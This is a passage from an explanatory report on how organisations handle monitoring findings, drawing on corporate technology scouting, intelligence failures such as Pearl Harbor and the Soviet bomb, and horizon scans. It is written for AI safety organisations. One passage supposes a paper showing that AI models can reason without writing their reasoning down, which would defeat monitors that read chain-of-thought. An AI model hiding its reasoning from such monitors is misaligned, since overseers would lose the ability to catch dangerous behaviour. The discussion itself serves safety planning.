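Specialists also need somebody to check the papers they reject. If the foundations of their subfield shift, they may be the most inclined to dismiss the first papers about it. When the team checks its sample of rejected papers, a colleague from outside the subfield could read them and ask the specialist to explain the rejections in plain words. The water-jug experiment suggests that even a reminder to look for a simpler method can help.

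## Why do companies ignore what their technology scouts find?

A monitor who has judged an advance correctly still has to get somebody to act on it, a problem that large companies with technology scouts have long faced. Scouts do much the same job as gatekeepers, except that managers appoint them and they may work thousands of miles from the colleagues they are meant to inform. One researcher who checked what happened to a scouting unit's reports found that about two-thirds had not led even to a meeting.

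### How a scouting unit works

The best-documented scouting units belong to European telecommunications companies, whose business had been disrupted by mobile phones and then the internet. Rohrbeck (2010), in *Harnessing a network of experts for competitive advantage*, studied Deutsche Telekom, British Telecom and Telefónica through 43 interviews. Rohrbeck (2011), in *Corporate Foresight*, describes scout networks at three unnamed telecommunications companies in more detail. One manager said his company had survived the arrival of mobile phones only because it was still a state-owned monopoly. Rohrbeck was an insider who coordinated the tracking of new technology at Deutsche Telekom's laboratories, which also paid for the research behind the book.

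All three companies used both employees and outsiders as scouts. They hired outsiders mainly for regions where they had few contacts, such as Asia, sometimes for only two days a week. These outsiders knew the local industry but often did not know what the company's units needed, which made their reports less useful. Scouts also compared notes with one another. This helped them check early signs and gave them information to offer sources such as professors and suppliers, who have little reason to keep talking to someone who only asks questions.

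Rohrbeck (2007) points out in *Technology Scouting* that scouts can hear of a technology before it appears in the papers and patents that the companies could have searched instead. Scouts also cope better than searches when the vocabulary is unsettled. When users began to supply the content of websites, people called this Web 2.0, crowdsourcing or user-generated content, so a search for any one of these terms would have found only part of what was happening.

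Deutsche Telekom collected its scouts' findings in a regular report called the Technology Radar. *Technology Radar*, an account by UXBerlin, an outside contractor that scouted Japan and Korea, mentions more than 200 topics delivered and more than three dozen technologies profiled, including household robots and sensor networks for disasters. According to Rohrbeck, Heuer and Arnold's *The Technology Radar* (2006), experts rated each technology on its likely effect on the market and how hard it would be to put into practice, and a radar-style chart showed how close it was to becoming a product. These ratings helped readers compare technologies but did not show a particular unit which of its plans was now out of date.

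Readers also had little say in what they received. *Strategic Foresight in multinational enterprises* (Rohrbeck, Arnold and Heuer, 2007) describes three units at Deutsche Telekom that published scanning reports for the whole company. Readers could not specify what they wanted to know or in how much detail, but business units could ask for a workshop or an interview about the results.

In one case this arrangement worked well. One report described how groups on the internet solve their own problems and in doing so start wider trends. Another described the trouble people had juggling phone calls, emails and text messages. At a one-day workshop, strategists, technical experts and product managers combined the two into an idea for helping communities keep in touch. Staff then studied the customers and the technology, wrote a project proposal and built two prototypes, one of which helped mothers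 fit their children's sport around household chores. But Rohrbeck and colleagues all worked for the company, chose a successful case, and do not say how many reports led nowhere.

Employees who scouted gained mainly recognition and better contacts with colleagues, and only one company in Rohrbeck's book mentioned scouting in its bonus scheme. Outside scouts received a regular fee or a payment for each relevant technology, and some hoped to win consulting work. Academics shared what they knew in the hope of joint research projects. These rewards probably push scouts towards the familiar, because a scout who earns praise or fees when colleagues find a report relevant has a reason to report what those colleagues already like.

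### What became of 137 reports

*Connecting the dots* (Monteiro, 2008) is a study of a large European telecommunications company, which Monteiro calls Europ Telco. He interviewed its managers and scouts and had access to the database of scouts' reports. The company had opened a scouting unit in Palo Alto, California, in 2000 and staffed it with career managers, most of whom had been with the company for more than ten years. The table shows roughly what the unit did each year from 2003 to 2005.

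| Stage | Number a year | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Companies the scouts had some contact with | 800–1,200 | |
| Formal meetings with a company | about 200 | about 20% |
| Memos recommending a technology | about 46 | about 23% |
| Memos that a unit in Europe followed up | 16 | 35% |

Over the three years, the scouts wrote up 137 technologies that Monteiro could examine, and units followed up 48 of them (35%). That is a generous measure of success, because following up usually meant only arranging a meeting with the technology's maker. The scouts could not make units do even that. One described replying to his own unanswered emails as many as six times.

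The memos were one to four pages long and followed a standard form with 26 fields. Most fields held facts such as the maker's customers, competitors and funding. Scouts thought the most important field was the one explaining why the technology mattered to Europ Telco. To fill it in, they had to know what the company's units were struggling with, and nobody had written that down. The head of scouting flew back to Europe about every two months and held 15 to 20 meetings in a week, half of them to learn how the company's priorities had changed. He estimated that his scouts spent as much time searching inside the company as outside it.

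Managers were reluctant to tell the scouts about their problems, because doing so exposed their weaknesses to other parts of the company. One technology director thought it even more important for scouts to understand what he could not do. A safety organisation's monitor may have the same trouble. Colleagues will happily list the subjects they work on, but they may be slower to say which assumption in their work worries them.

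### Findings that clash with the business

When Monteiro asked managers why units ignored some memos, they rarely blamed the technology. Several talked about fit, and one said that managers had "anti-bodies" to technologies that contradicted their convictions.

Europ Telco seems to have had people who could understand most of what its scouts sent, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain why it ignored their findings. Monteiro compared the company's patents with those of the makers of the outside technologies. In 98% of the cases he could compare, both held patents in the same broad class, and in 73% they shared a narrower subclass. Many of the makers had no patents, so the check does not cover every memo.

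Monteiro calls the problem knowledge dissonance, meaning that a finding contradicts how a unit's managers think about their business. His clearest example is internet calling, which both Skype and Vonage offered. Telephone companies understood the technology behind both services, and the technical knowledge needed was similar. Vonage charged a monthly subscription and supplied a box to plug in at home, much as a telephone company would, and many telephone companies later copied its model. Skype's business model was very different from the telephone companies'. Managers' understanding of the technology would therefore not have predicted which service they would welcome.

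Scouts also found that business units were more willing to act on a technology that other companies already used or had invested in. Sometimes Europ Telco's own laboratories had developed something similar, but the business units had shown no interest until it arrived from outside with paying customers. Monteiro cites a similar case at Xerox, which developed the technology for an online document service three years before its competitors but did not offer the service until other companies had launched similar ones. This defeats part of the purpose of the scouting unit, which Europ Telco had set up to hear about new technologies early.

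### What the regression found

To estimate how much each factor mattered, Monteiro used a regression, a statistical method that relates an outcome to several factors at once. The outcome was whether a unit followed up a memo. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a follow-up, each x is a factor such as the degree of clash, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. The odds of a follow-up are p / (1 − p), and a factor with a negative weight lowers them. At the average rate of 35%, the odds are 0.54. A factor that halved the odds would reduce the chance of a follow-up to 21%, which is more than half of 35% (17.5%).

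Companies were less likely to act on a scout's find if it clashed with the receiving unit's business model, and this was the most reliable result. They were more likely to act if the technology had proved itself in the market, if scouts named a specific manager or team who could use it, and if scouts spent more time learning what units needed and promoting the memo to colleagues. Time spent searching outside the company had no significant effect.

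Monteiro had also expected a clash to matter less when the technology had proved itself in the market, because a manager who sees customers paying for a rival approach might start to doubt the company's own. He found no sign of this. The sample was probably too small to detect a modest effect, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good evidence alone will persuade a reluctant reader.

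Monteiro's evidence is limited. He studied one company and had complete data for only 109 of the 137 memos. If units followed up the usual 35% of those, the regression had about 38 successes from which to test seven hypotheses and estimate the effects of a set of control variables. The scouts rated how badly each technology clashed with the business, probably after learning which memos had failed, and may have been more inclined to remember a clash in those cases. Monteiro reduced some of the risk of error by asking a second scout to rate 30 of the technologies. The two sets of answers agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.91. He also contacted the receiving units about 15 of the recorded successes, and they confirmed all of them.

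The finding about outside searching comes from a regression that compared only technologies that had already earned a memo, so each had passed the scouts' own screening. Hard work outside the company may well have improved which technologies reached that stage, but the regression could not detect this. The result suggests that extra time spent on a technology outside the company does little to get its memo answered, not that scouts can stop searching.

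The data also do not show that the units were wrong to ignore the other 89 technologies, because Monteiro did not follow what happened to them. Some were probably poor, and adopting others might have destroyed revenue.

### Four ways of passing on a finding

Scouts can get better at this with time. *The external knowledge sourcing process in multinational corporations* (Monteiro and Birkinshaw, 2017) traces how a European telecommunications company's scouting unit in Silicon Valley developed during the 2000s. It identifies four approaches, which the scouts built up in sequence as they gained skill and credibility. INSEAD Knowledge's *Generate More Value From Your External Knowledge Sourcing* explains each one for managers. The policy institute whose hospital plan assumes eight months of notice shows how the approaches differ.

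1. In channelling, the scout passes on information without a precise idea of what the company needs. At the institute, an analyst would forward the new figures on open-weight models to everybody.
2. In translating, the scout restates the finding in terms of something colleagues already care about. Executives in Europe dismissed gamification, the use of game techniques in business and education, as a fad until scouts linked it to the company's work on very fast broadband. The analyst would tell the author of the hospital plan that the period of notice had shortened.
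3. In matchmaking, the scout introduces a particular outsider to a particular colleague and persuades both that they will benefit. The analyst would arrange a call between the plan's author and the people who tested the models.
4. In transforming, the scout questions how colleagues have defined the problem and keeps working with them on a better definition. The analyst would ask whether hospitals should rely on a fixed period of notice at all.

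Only transforming deals directly with a finding that clashes with the plan. It also requires the most from the scout, who needs long experience of the outside field and strong relationships with the managers concerned. A new monitoring team may therefore make its most important findings before anybody trusts it enough to listen. The evidence comes from a single unit, though, and a scout with an established reputation might skip some of the earlier stages.

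A company's performance also affects how its scouts present what they find. IESE Insight's *For better, for worse* summarises what Klueter and Monteiro concluded from interviews with 15 senior managers who had experience of scouting. Companies that are doing badly want ready-made solutions, so scouts present outside technology as a replacement for what the company has. Companies that are doing well give scouts more freedom, and the scouts present their finds as additions to the company's own research. Companies that perform about as well as they had hoped make little effort to look outside. Companies probably resist additions less than replacements, but some findings do mean that existing work should stop, and a scout who always describes finds as additions will hide this.

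### Polaroid and digital cameras

Polaroid, a better-known company, is an example of how far a clash can go. It made instant cameras, which produce a print within minutes, and sold them cheaply, making its money on the film. In *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) used interviews and records to reconstruct how the company responded to digital imaging.

Polaroid saw digital imaging coming, and by 1989 it was spending 42% of its research and development budget on the technology. By 1992 it had a working prototype of a digital camera with a 1.9-million-pixel sensor, when most competitors' sensors had about 480,000 pixels. But it did not sell a digital camera until 1996, when more than 40 other companies were already selling them.

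Tripsas and Gavetti attribute the delay mainly to the beliefs of senior managers, who thought that customers would always want a printed photograph and that a company could not make money on hardware. The staff Polaroid had hired for its digital work disagreed, and proposed selling cameras at profit margins well below those on film, which senior managers saw little reason to accept. The managers objected to a business without film, not to the technology, which they had paid for. Monteiro found much the same kind of clash.

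Polaroid managed the first three of the four steps in monitoring. It noticed the development, understood a good deal of what it meant, and told the people in charge. It failed at the last step because those people kept the plan. Their reasons for keeping it rested on a belief about film that they seem not to have tested.

Other factors may explain part of Polaroid's failure. In the late 1980s it took on heavy debt to fight off a hostile takeover, leaving less money for a risky new business. It also had little experience making cheap electronics or selling them through electronics shops. Acting sooner might not have saved the company, which filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Kodak became one of the largest sellers of digital cameras in the United States and still went bankrupt in 2012, because digital cameras never earned what film had. Tripsas and Gavetti studied only Polaroid, so they could not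 measure how much managers' beliefs mattered compared with debt and a declining market.

### Nokia and the smartphone

Nokia was the world's largest maker of mobile phones when Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007. In an internal presentation that month, now in a public archive at Aalto University in Finland, Nokia staff treated the iPhone as a serious competitor and recommended developing a touch-screen interface. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

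Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, explain Nokia's decline between 2005 and 2010 using 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts. In their account, fear stopped information from moving between levels of the company. Top managers were afraid of competitors and of disappointing shareholders, so they pressed for new phones quickly without fully revealing how serious they thought the threat was. Middle managers were afraid of their superiors, some of whom were known for shouting at people who brought bad news, so they kept quiet about the weaknesses of Nokia's operating system, Symbian, or gave optimistic reports. Top managers therefore overestimated what their engineers could deliver and put too little into the long job of building a better system.

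Nokia failed mainly at the third step, telling the person whose decision the finding affects. Anybody could buy Apple's phone, but Nokia's top managers lacked information about the company's own ability to respond. People inside the company had that information, but discouraging memos often never reached the top managers. Monteiro's method could not have detected this failure, because he counted memos that units had received and ignored.

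Fear is a plausible cause, but the interviewees were explaining a defeat after the fact, and they may have found it more comfortable to blame frightening bosses than their own mistakes. The economics of smartphones also worked against Nokia. Developers write apps for the systems with the most users, and users choose the systems with the most apps, so the market had room for only about two. BlackBerry, Palm and Microsoft also lost out, and the same fears are unlikely to have held back all three.

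Opinions of Nokia also changed with its results. In the preface to Rohrbeck's 2011 book, two managers at Deutsche Telekom's laboratories present Nokia as a company that repeatedly reinvents its business, unlike Kodak. If Nokia had recovered, writers might now describe the same pressure from the top as determined leadership.

### What safety organisations are likeliest to drop

Nobody seems to have counted what safety organisations do with their monitors' findings, so the lesson for them is inferred from companies. Where a company has products to protect, a safety organisation has a research agenda and a threat model, which is its account of how AI could cause serious harm. Staff have built careers on these and funders have paid for them, so the organisation is most likely to ignore findings that contradict them.

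Suppose a research group develops ways to catch dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. A paper then shows that a model can reason just as well without writing anything down. The researchers would understand the paper at once, perhaps better than anyone else. But accepting it could mean giving up several years of work, so they would have a strong motive to find the experiment too small or the method impractical. They might also be right, since many early results fail at larger scale. But they may hold this paper to a higher standard of proof than one that supports their approach.

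The bias can lead to undue alarm as well as complacency. An organisation whose threat model predicts rapid progress in hacking will tend to believe reports of it. It may be slower to accept evidence that a danger is receding, or that the real danger lies in an area it does not work on.

Just as companies are drawn to wait for paying customers, safety organisations can be drawn to wait for a released model that plainly shows the ability in question. By then, much of the lead time has gone.

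Safety organisations differ from companies in some ways that reduce this risk. A nonprofit with five staff has few layers of management to hold up bad news, and changing its mind does not usually destroy its income. But the director of a small organisation often devised its threat model, and a junior monitor may be no more willing to contradict the director than Nokia's middle managers were to contradict their superiors. Grants can make this worse when they commit the organisation to particular projects for two or three years.

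Large companies sometimes make disagreement part of somebody's job. Rohrbeck's paper *Corporate Foresight*, based on 107 interviews, calls this the opponent role, in which foresight staff challenge existing projects to improve them. The book with the same main title describes a similar practice at a telecommunications company, whose foresight unit held regular workshops to confront research projects with news from outside. Deutsche Telekom later moved much of its information-gathering to web tools, but according to Future Screening (2013) it kept face-to-face workshops for controversial findings. A safety organisation could do this with little extra work by asking its monitor to bring the strongest recent evidence against one current project to a meeting each month.

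The opponent role does not guarantee that anybody will listen, and people may learn to treat the challenge as a ritual. Requiring the project's lead to answer in writing would help a little, because the lead would have to give a reason for keeping the plan and could also name the evidence that would change their mind. If Polaroid's managers had written down in 1992 what level of digital camera sales would prove them wrong about film, their colleagues could have held them to it when sales reached that level.

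## Why do intelligence agencies miss warnings they already hold?

Like Polaroid and Nokia, intelligence agencies have ignored good information, in their case about wars. Governments often open their files to investigators after such failures, so historians can trace some warnings almost message by message.

### Pearl Harbor

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the information the US government held before Japan's surprise attack on the American naval base in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. She divided it into signals, which pointed to the attack, and noise, which was everything else. The government had plenty of signals, but they were scattered among army, navy and State Department offices, and nobody saw them all together. Conflicting and mistaken reports arrived at the same time, which made the signals harder to pick out. According to the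 Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, her analysis was so forceful that people in national security call this difficulty "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem".

In 1941, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. In one sent that September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report on the warships in each. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and most of the officers who saw the message in Washington put it down to Japanese thoroughness. They did not forward it to the commanders in Hawaii.

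People also interpreted the signals according to what they expected. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* explains, American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. On 27 November the navy sent its commanders an explicit war warning, but it named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets. The army's commander in Hawaii was more worried about sabotage, so his men parked their aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which left them exposed to bombing. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft approaching, and the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due from California.

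Meanwhile, the navy's radio analysts had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, which had stopped transmitting, and assumed they were in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a mathematical model of warning to the case and treats the silence as a strong signal that analysts misread.

Wohlstetter argued that governments should decide in advance which actions make sense on ambiguous signals, because she did not expect better analysis to remove the uncertainty. These actions must use few enough resources that governments can repeat them, since most of the signals that prompt them will be false alarms. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that military planners still divide warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones, which gives policymakers a false sense of security while they wait for certainty.

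### Was the evidence really there?

Some historians think Wohlstetter overestimated how much the government knew. David Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor*, blamed collection more than analysis. None of the messages that American codebreakers had read mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, partly because Japan had not told its own diplomats about it. The navy had also intercepted Japanese naval messages, but it had only a few people working on the code and could not yet read them. Codebreakers deciphered many of these messages after the war. Frederick Parker (1994), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, argued that the messages would have given a much clearer picture if the navy had put more people on the code in 1941.

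Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy could read enough of Japan's naval code to learn that Japan would attack Midway, another Pacific base, and roughly when. The American fleet was waiting and won the battle. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compares the two cases and concludes that warnings prevent attacks when they are specific and the leaders who receive them are willing to listen.

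This dispute affects how a monitoring team should spend its money. If Wohlstetter is right, another source may add mostly noise, and the team would do better to combine the information it has and prepare for ambiguity. If Kahn is right, the team may need a source it lacks, such as a contact inside an AI company. Midway supports Kahn's view that collection matters, but the navy also had a commander who believed his analysts.

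### Betts on why failures are inevitable

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, doubts that any reform can prevent every disaster, though better collection might have prevented a particular one. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that evidence is usually ambiguous and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He also found that the usual remedies either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

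One remedy is to plan for the worst case, but this is expensive, and leaders learn to discount analysts who do it routinely. Another is to appoint a devil's advocate, but colleagues may stop listening to somebody whose job is to disagree. A third is to make the warning system more sensitive. Betts points out that this reduces the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive, a problem usually called alert fatigue.

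Remedies can also conflict. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, officials disregarded raw warning signs because analysts had concluded in their finished reports that war was unlikely. A US Senate committee criticised leaders for the opposite mistake in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, when relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis contributed to the intelligence failure. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed that Israel set up several new intelligence bodies. Betts noted that the United States already had an equivalent of each, and its agencies had missed the war too.

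Secrecy produces the same conflict. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, overseers wanted agencies to restrict who saw secret reports. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 they wanted agencies to share more, as the Federation of American Scientists (2007) notes in its account of Betts's later book. Another popular reform brings analysts from several agencies into one centre. *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of the same book, reports Betts's view that these centres reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing.

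Betts's argument shows that some failures will always happen, but not that any particular one was unavoidable. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart counted 23 opportunities to disrupt the 11 September plot that the CIA and the FBI missed. She traced these misses largely to organisational faults, including poor information sharing and a lack of incentives to share.

Israel's failure in 1973 also looks partly preventable. The day before the attack, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. The country's leaders did not know this, because they received only the agency's official estimate. Sending them the analysts' individual judgements would have taken almost no effort.

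Even so, the problem has outlasted many reforms. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) describes the paradox left by Betts's work: accurate signals always exist somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures keep happening.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is a closer parallel to AI monitoring, because analysts had to judge how quickly a secretive rival was developing a technology. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had again put the most probable date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950.

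Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, explains why the CIA's analysts were so wrong about the Soviet atomic programme. The analysts were mostly physicists and engineers who hoped to follow the programme through published papers, but by early 1948 the CIA's field officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. Because the analysts couldn't see the work itself, they estimated the programme's inputs, above all uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up much of the supply elsewhere. The analysts also thought that export controls were keeping the Soviets short of equipment.

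They then assumed that the Soviet programme would move no faster than the American one had. But the Soviets had German scientists, American technical reports and spies inside the American bomb project, and they knew that a bomb would work. Burr (2009), who collected declassified documents on the case, estimates that the spies saved the Soviets a year or two.

The analysts had evidence against their main assumption. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for such pure calcium on that scale was making uranium metal. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's account, and shipping papers showed that some of the calcium went to a Soviet uranium plant.

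Analysts calculated from these deliveries that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and saw that this implied two large reactors. But they believed the country did not have enough ore to supply them, so in June 1947 they concluded that the programme was going badly. In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since at least 1946.

A year later the analysts accepted that they had underestimated the Soviet supply of uranium ore. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), they raised their forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could build but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first one. They had originally justified that date by a shortage of ore, but it no longer seems to have depended on one.

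After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, but he was measuring from the earliest date it had thought possible, not the one it had thought most probable. His assistant director for scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, blamed the analysts' reliance on old geological data. Steury adds that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

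Safety organisations make a similar inference when they judge an AI company's progress by how many chips it has. The estimate may be sound, but they need to ask what evidence they would expect if it were wrong, and whether anyone has already reported it.

### How the Air Force caught the test

The United States detected the explosion because some officials had prepared for a test to come sooner than analysts expected. In September 1947 the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, ordered the air force to set up a system to detect foreign atomic tests. By spring 1949 its weather planes were regularly flying over the northern Pacific with paper filters to catch radioactive dust.

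On 3 September one of these planes flew from Japan to Alaska. Northrup and Rock report in the CIA's journal that its first filter gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter. The air force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 to 50 only a month before. Under the old threshold, that filter would not have triggered an alert, but a second filter from the same plane, which gave 153, would have.

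This was the system's 112th alert. The first 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes, but staff treated each one as a possible test. Although a chart from Friday's briefing still gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, the staff sent up more planes. Special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples in two weeks, and laboratories found that the dust came from a recent plutonium explosion. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

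A Pentagon research board had cut the staff's first funding request from $30 million to $6 million. On 16 September, while laboratories were still analysing the dust, the board ordered the staff to stop spending, but they persuaded its chairman to reverse the order.

News of the radioactivity did not reach everyone who needed it. In a CIA memo of 9 September 1949, Hillenkoetter gave Truman four possible causes, starting with an atomic explosion in Asia, and restricted who could see the memo. On 20 September, other CIA staff issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr blames the staff's detachment from scientific intelligence, and Hillenkoetter's secrecy probably contributed.

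### When is a weak sign worth acting on?

The air force did what Wohlstetter later recommended and acted on signs that were almost always false. This is worthwhile when the expected loss from waiting is greater than the effort of preparing. Suppose an evaluator can prepare a test early with one unit of effort, perhaps a month of one person's time, and that not having the test ready when a dangerous model arrives would mean a loss of 20 units. Preparing takes one unit whether or not the danger is real, while waiting loses 20p units on average, where p is the probability that the danger is real. So the evaluator should prepare whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

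Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance of such a model arriving soon, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the original odds of 2 to 98 by four, giving 8 to 98. The new probability is 8/106, or about 7.5%, so the evaluator should act.

But the evaluator should also expect to look wrong more than nine times in ten, because the danger would be real in eight of 106 cases like this one. The table compares three policies over all 106 cases.

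| Policy | Spent on checks and responses | Losses | Total | Visible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to every sign | 106 | 0 | 106 | 98 false alarms |
| Ignore every sign | 0 | 160 | 160 | 8 missed dangers |
| Check every sign for 0.1, then respond to the real ones | 18.6 | 0 | 18.6 | None |

The evaluator who ignores every sign is right 92% of the time but loses about 50% more than the one who always responds. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year people told him war was coming and he denied it, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

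Checking first leads to by far the smallest loss, and the air force did roughly this with its extra flights and laboratory tests. The table assumes that the check never errs and that there is time to make one. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* includes lead time in its model because an analyst who waits for better evidence may leave too little time to respond.

Nobody can measure most of the inputs to this calculation. If the sign were only 2.5 times likelier when the danger is real, the probability would be just under 5% and the evaluator should do nothing. If preparing early averted only half the loss, the threshold would rise to 10%. A second, independent sign as strong as the first would raise the probability from 7.5% to about 25%, but two newsletters repeating the same rumour count as one sign. The calculation is most useful for showing colleagues which assumption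 they disagree about.

### What false alarms do to credibility

A monitor who acts on warnings that each have a 7.5% chance of being real has a 46% chance of being wrong the first ten times. Colleagues may well stop listening before the first real danger arrives. If the harm from lost trust after each false alarm is more than about 0.55 times the burden of a response, responding to every warning is no longer worthwhile.

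False alarms can make later warnings harder to act on, as Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, found in 1973. In May he thought an attack was likely and put the army on alert, against the view of military intelligence, but no attack came. According to a historian who wrote to Betts, Elazar found afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. In a smaller case at Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance more than an hour before the bombing. The base had received false submarine reports before, and officers were still waiting for confirmation when the planes arrived.

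A successful warning can do the same damage. If an enemy sees that its target is prepared and calls off the attack, the warning looks false. Similarly, if an AI company fixes a dangerous fault because an evaluator raised it, outsiders may later conclude that there was never any danger.

The best measurements of alert fatigue come from weather forecasting, and they conflict. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether coastal residents evacuated before a hurricane. This may be because tornado warnings give people minutes to decide, while hurricane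 warnings often give them days to examine the evidence. A director who receives a monitor's warning with its reasons is more like the coastal residents.

One way agencies have tried to protect their credibility is to state probabilities as numbers. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent (1964), recounts how his colleagues agreed in 1951 that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A monitor who writes "about 7.5%, and preparing would take one month" has told colleagues in advance that probably nothing will happen.

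Agencies also try to make alerts specific and temporary. In 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for terrorism risk, but the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and most people did not know how to respond to it. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date. A safety organisation could do the same with rumours about internal models, letting each warning lapse unless somebody finds new evidence for it.

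Leaders can also respond only partially to a warning. The day before the 1973 war, Elazar put Israel's regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) presents this as sensible risk management. But Israel did not call up its reserves, who made up most of the army, until the next morning. Partial measures protect a leader's credibility, but they may not be enough when the danger is real.

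Finally, an agency can earn trust by giving reassurance when the evidence supports it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one of the most important functions of American intelligence in tense periods of the Cold War was to tell leaders that the attack was not coming that day. The CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb did this well. It judged that Soviet moves in the late 1940s were unlikely to lead to war, and Steury reports that historians have vindicated that view. A monitoring team can do the same by telling colleagues which rumours it has examined and dismissed, and why.

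## How accurate are horizon scans when checked years later?

Horizon scans list developments that may take ten years to matter, and few of the people who run them go back to see how their lists turned out. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has run much the same scan every year since 2009, long enough for him and his colleagues to check the early ones.

### The yearly conservation scan

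Each year Sutherland's panel picks 15 little-known issues that could affect the world's wildlife over the next five to ten years. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes how the seventeenth scan worked.

1. Each of the 26 panellists, who were scientists, practitioners and policymakers, asked their contacts for ideas and submitted two to five issues. Together they consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues.
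2. The organisers dropped six issues about current changes in funding and merged duplicates, leaving 88.
3. Each panellist privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers sent out the list in three different orders, because people tire as they score, and then turned the scores into ranks.
4. The organisers drew up a shortlist of 35. They marked three issues as too well known, because more than 55% of the panel had heard of them, but let panellists argue for keeping such issues, and one stayed.
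5. Each panellist looked into four or five issues that somebody else had submitted. The panel met in September 2025, discussed all 35 and scored each one again after discussing it.
6. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks made the final list, which came out that December.

About one in six of the submitted issues made the list. They include weight-loss drugs, which might reduce demand for farmland, and the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave on battlefields, which can trap animals.

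Panellists score privately before they meet, so a confident speaker cannot sway the first round. Each shortlisted issue also gets a reader who did not propose it. Two submissions turned out to have been prepared with generative AI, and the panel examined them more closely. Neither reached the final 15, but two issues picked at random from the 88 would both have missed it about two times in three.

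### What became of the first list

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 topics from the 2009 scan through the scientific literature and the news. Five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to study the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* summarises this result as 11 of the 15 topics having grown in importance.

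That is a good result for topics the panel chose partly because few people had heard of them. But Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and the review had no comparison list. Research and news coverage grew for many environmental subjects over those ten years, so some of the 11 might have grown in importance as part of that wider trend. Comparing the chosen issues with those the 2009 panel considered and rejected would show how much the panel's judgement added.

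The review also measures only precision. It began with the 15 topics on the list, so it could not count important developments that the list had left out. No panel in 2009 could have named the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, which biologists developed in 2012 and which soon raised the prospect of altering whole wild populations. A panel that repeats the scan every year may catch such developments later, but measuring how often it does would require a separate list of developments that turned out to matter, compiled without looking at the scans.

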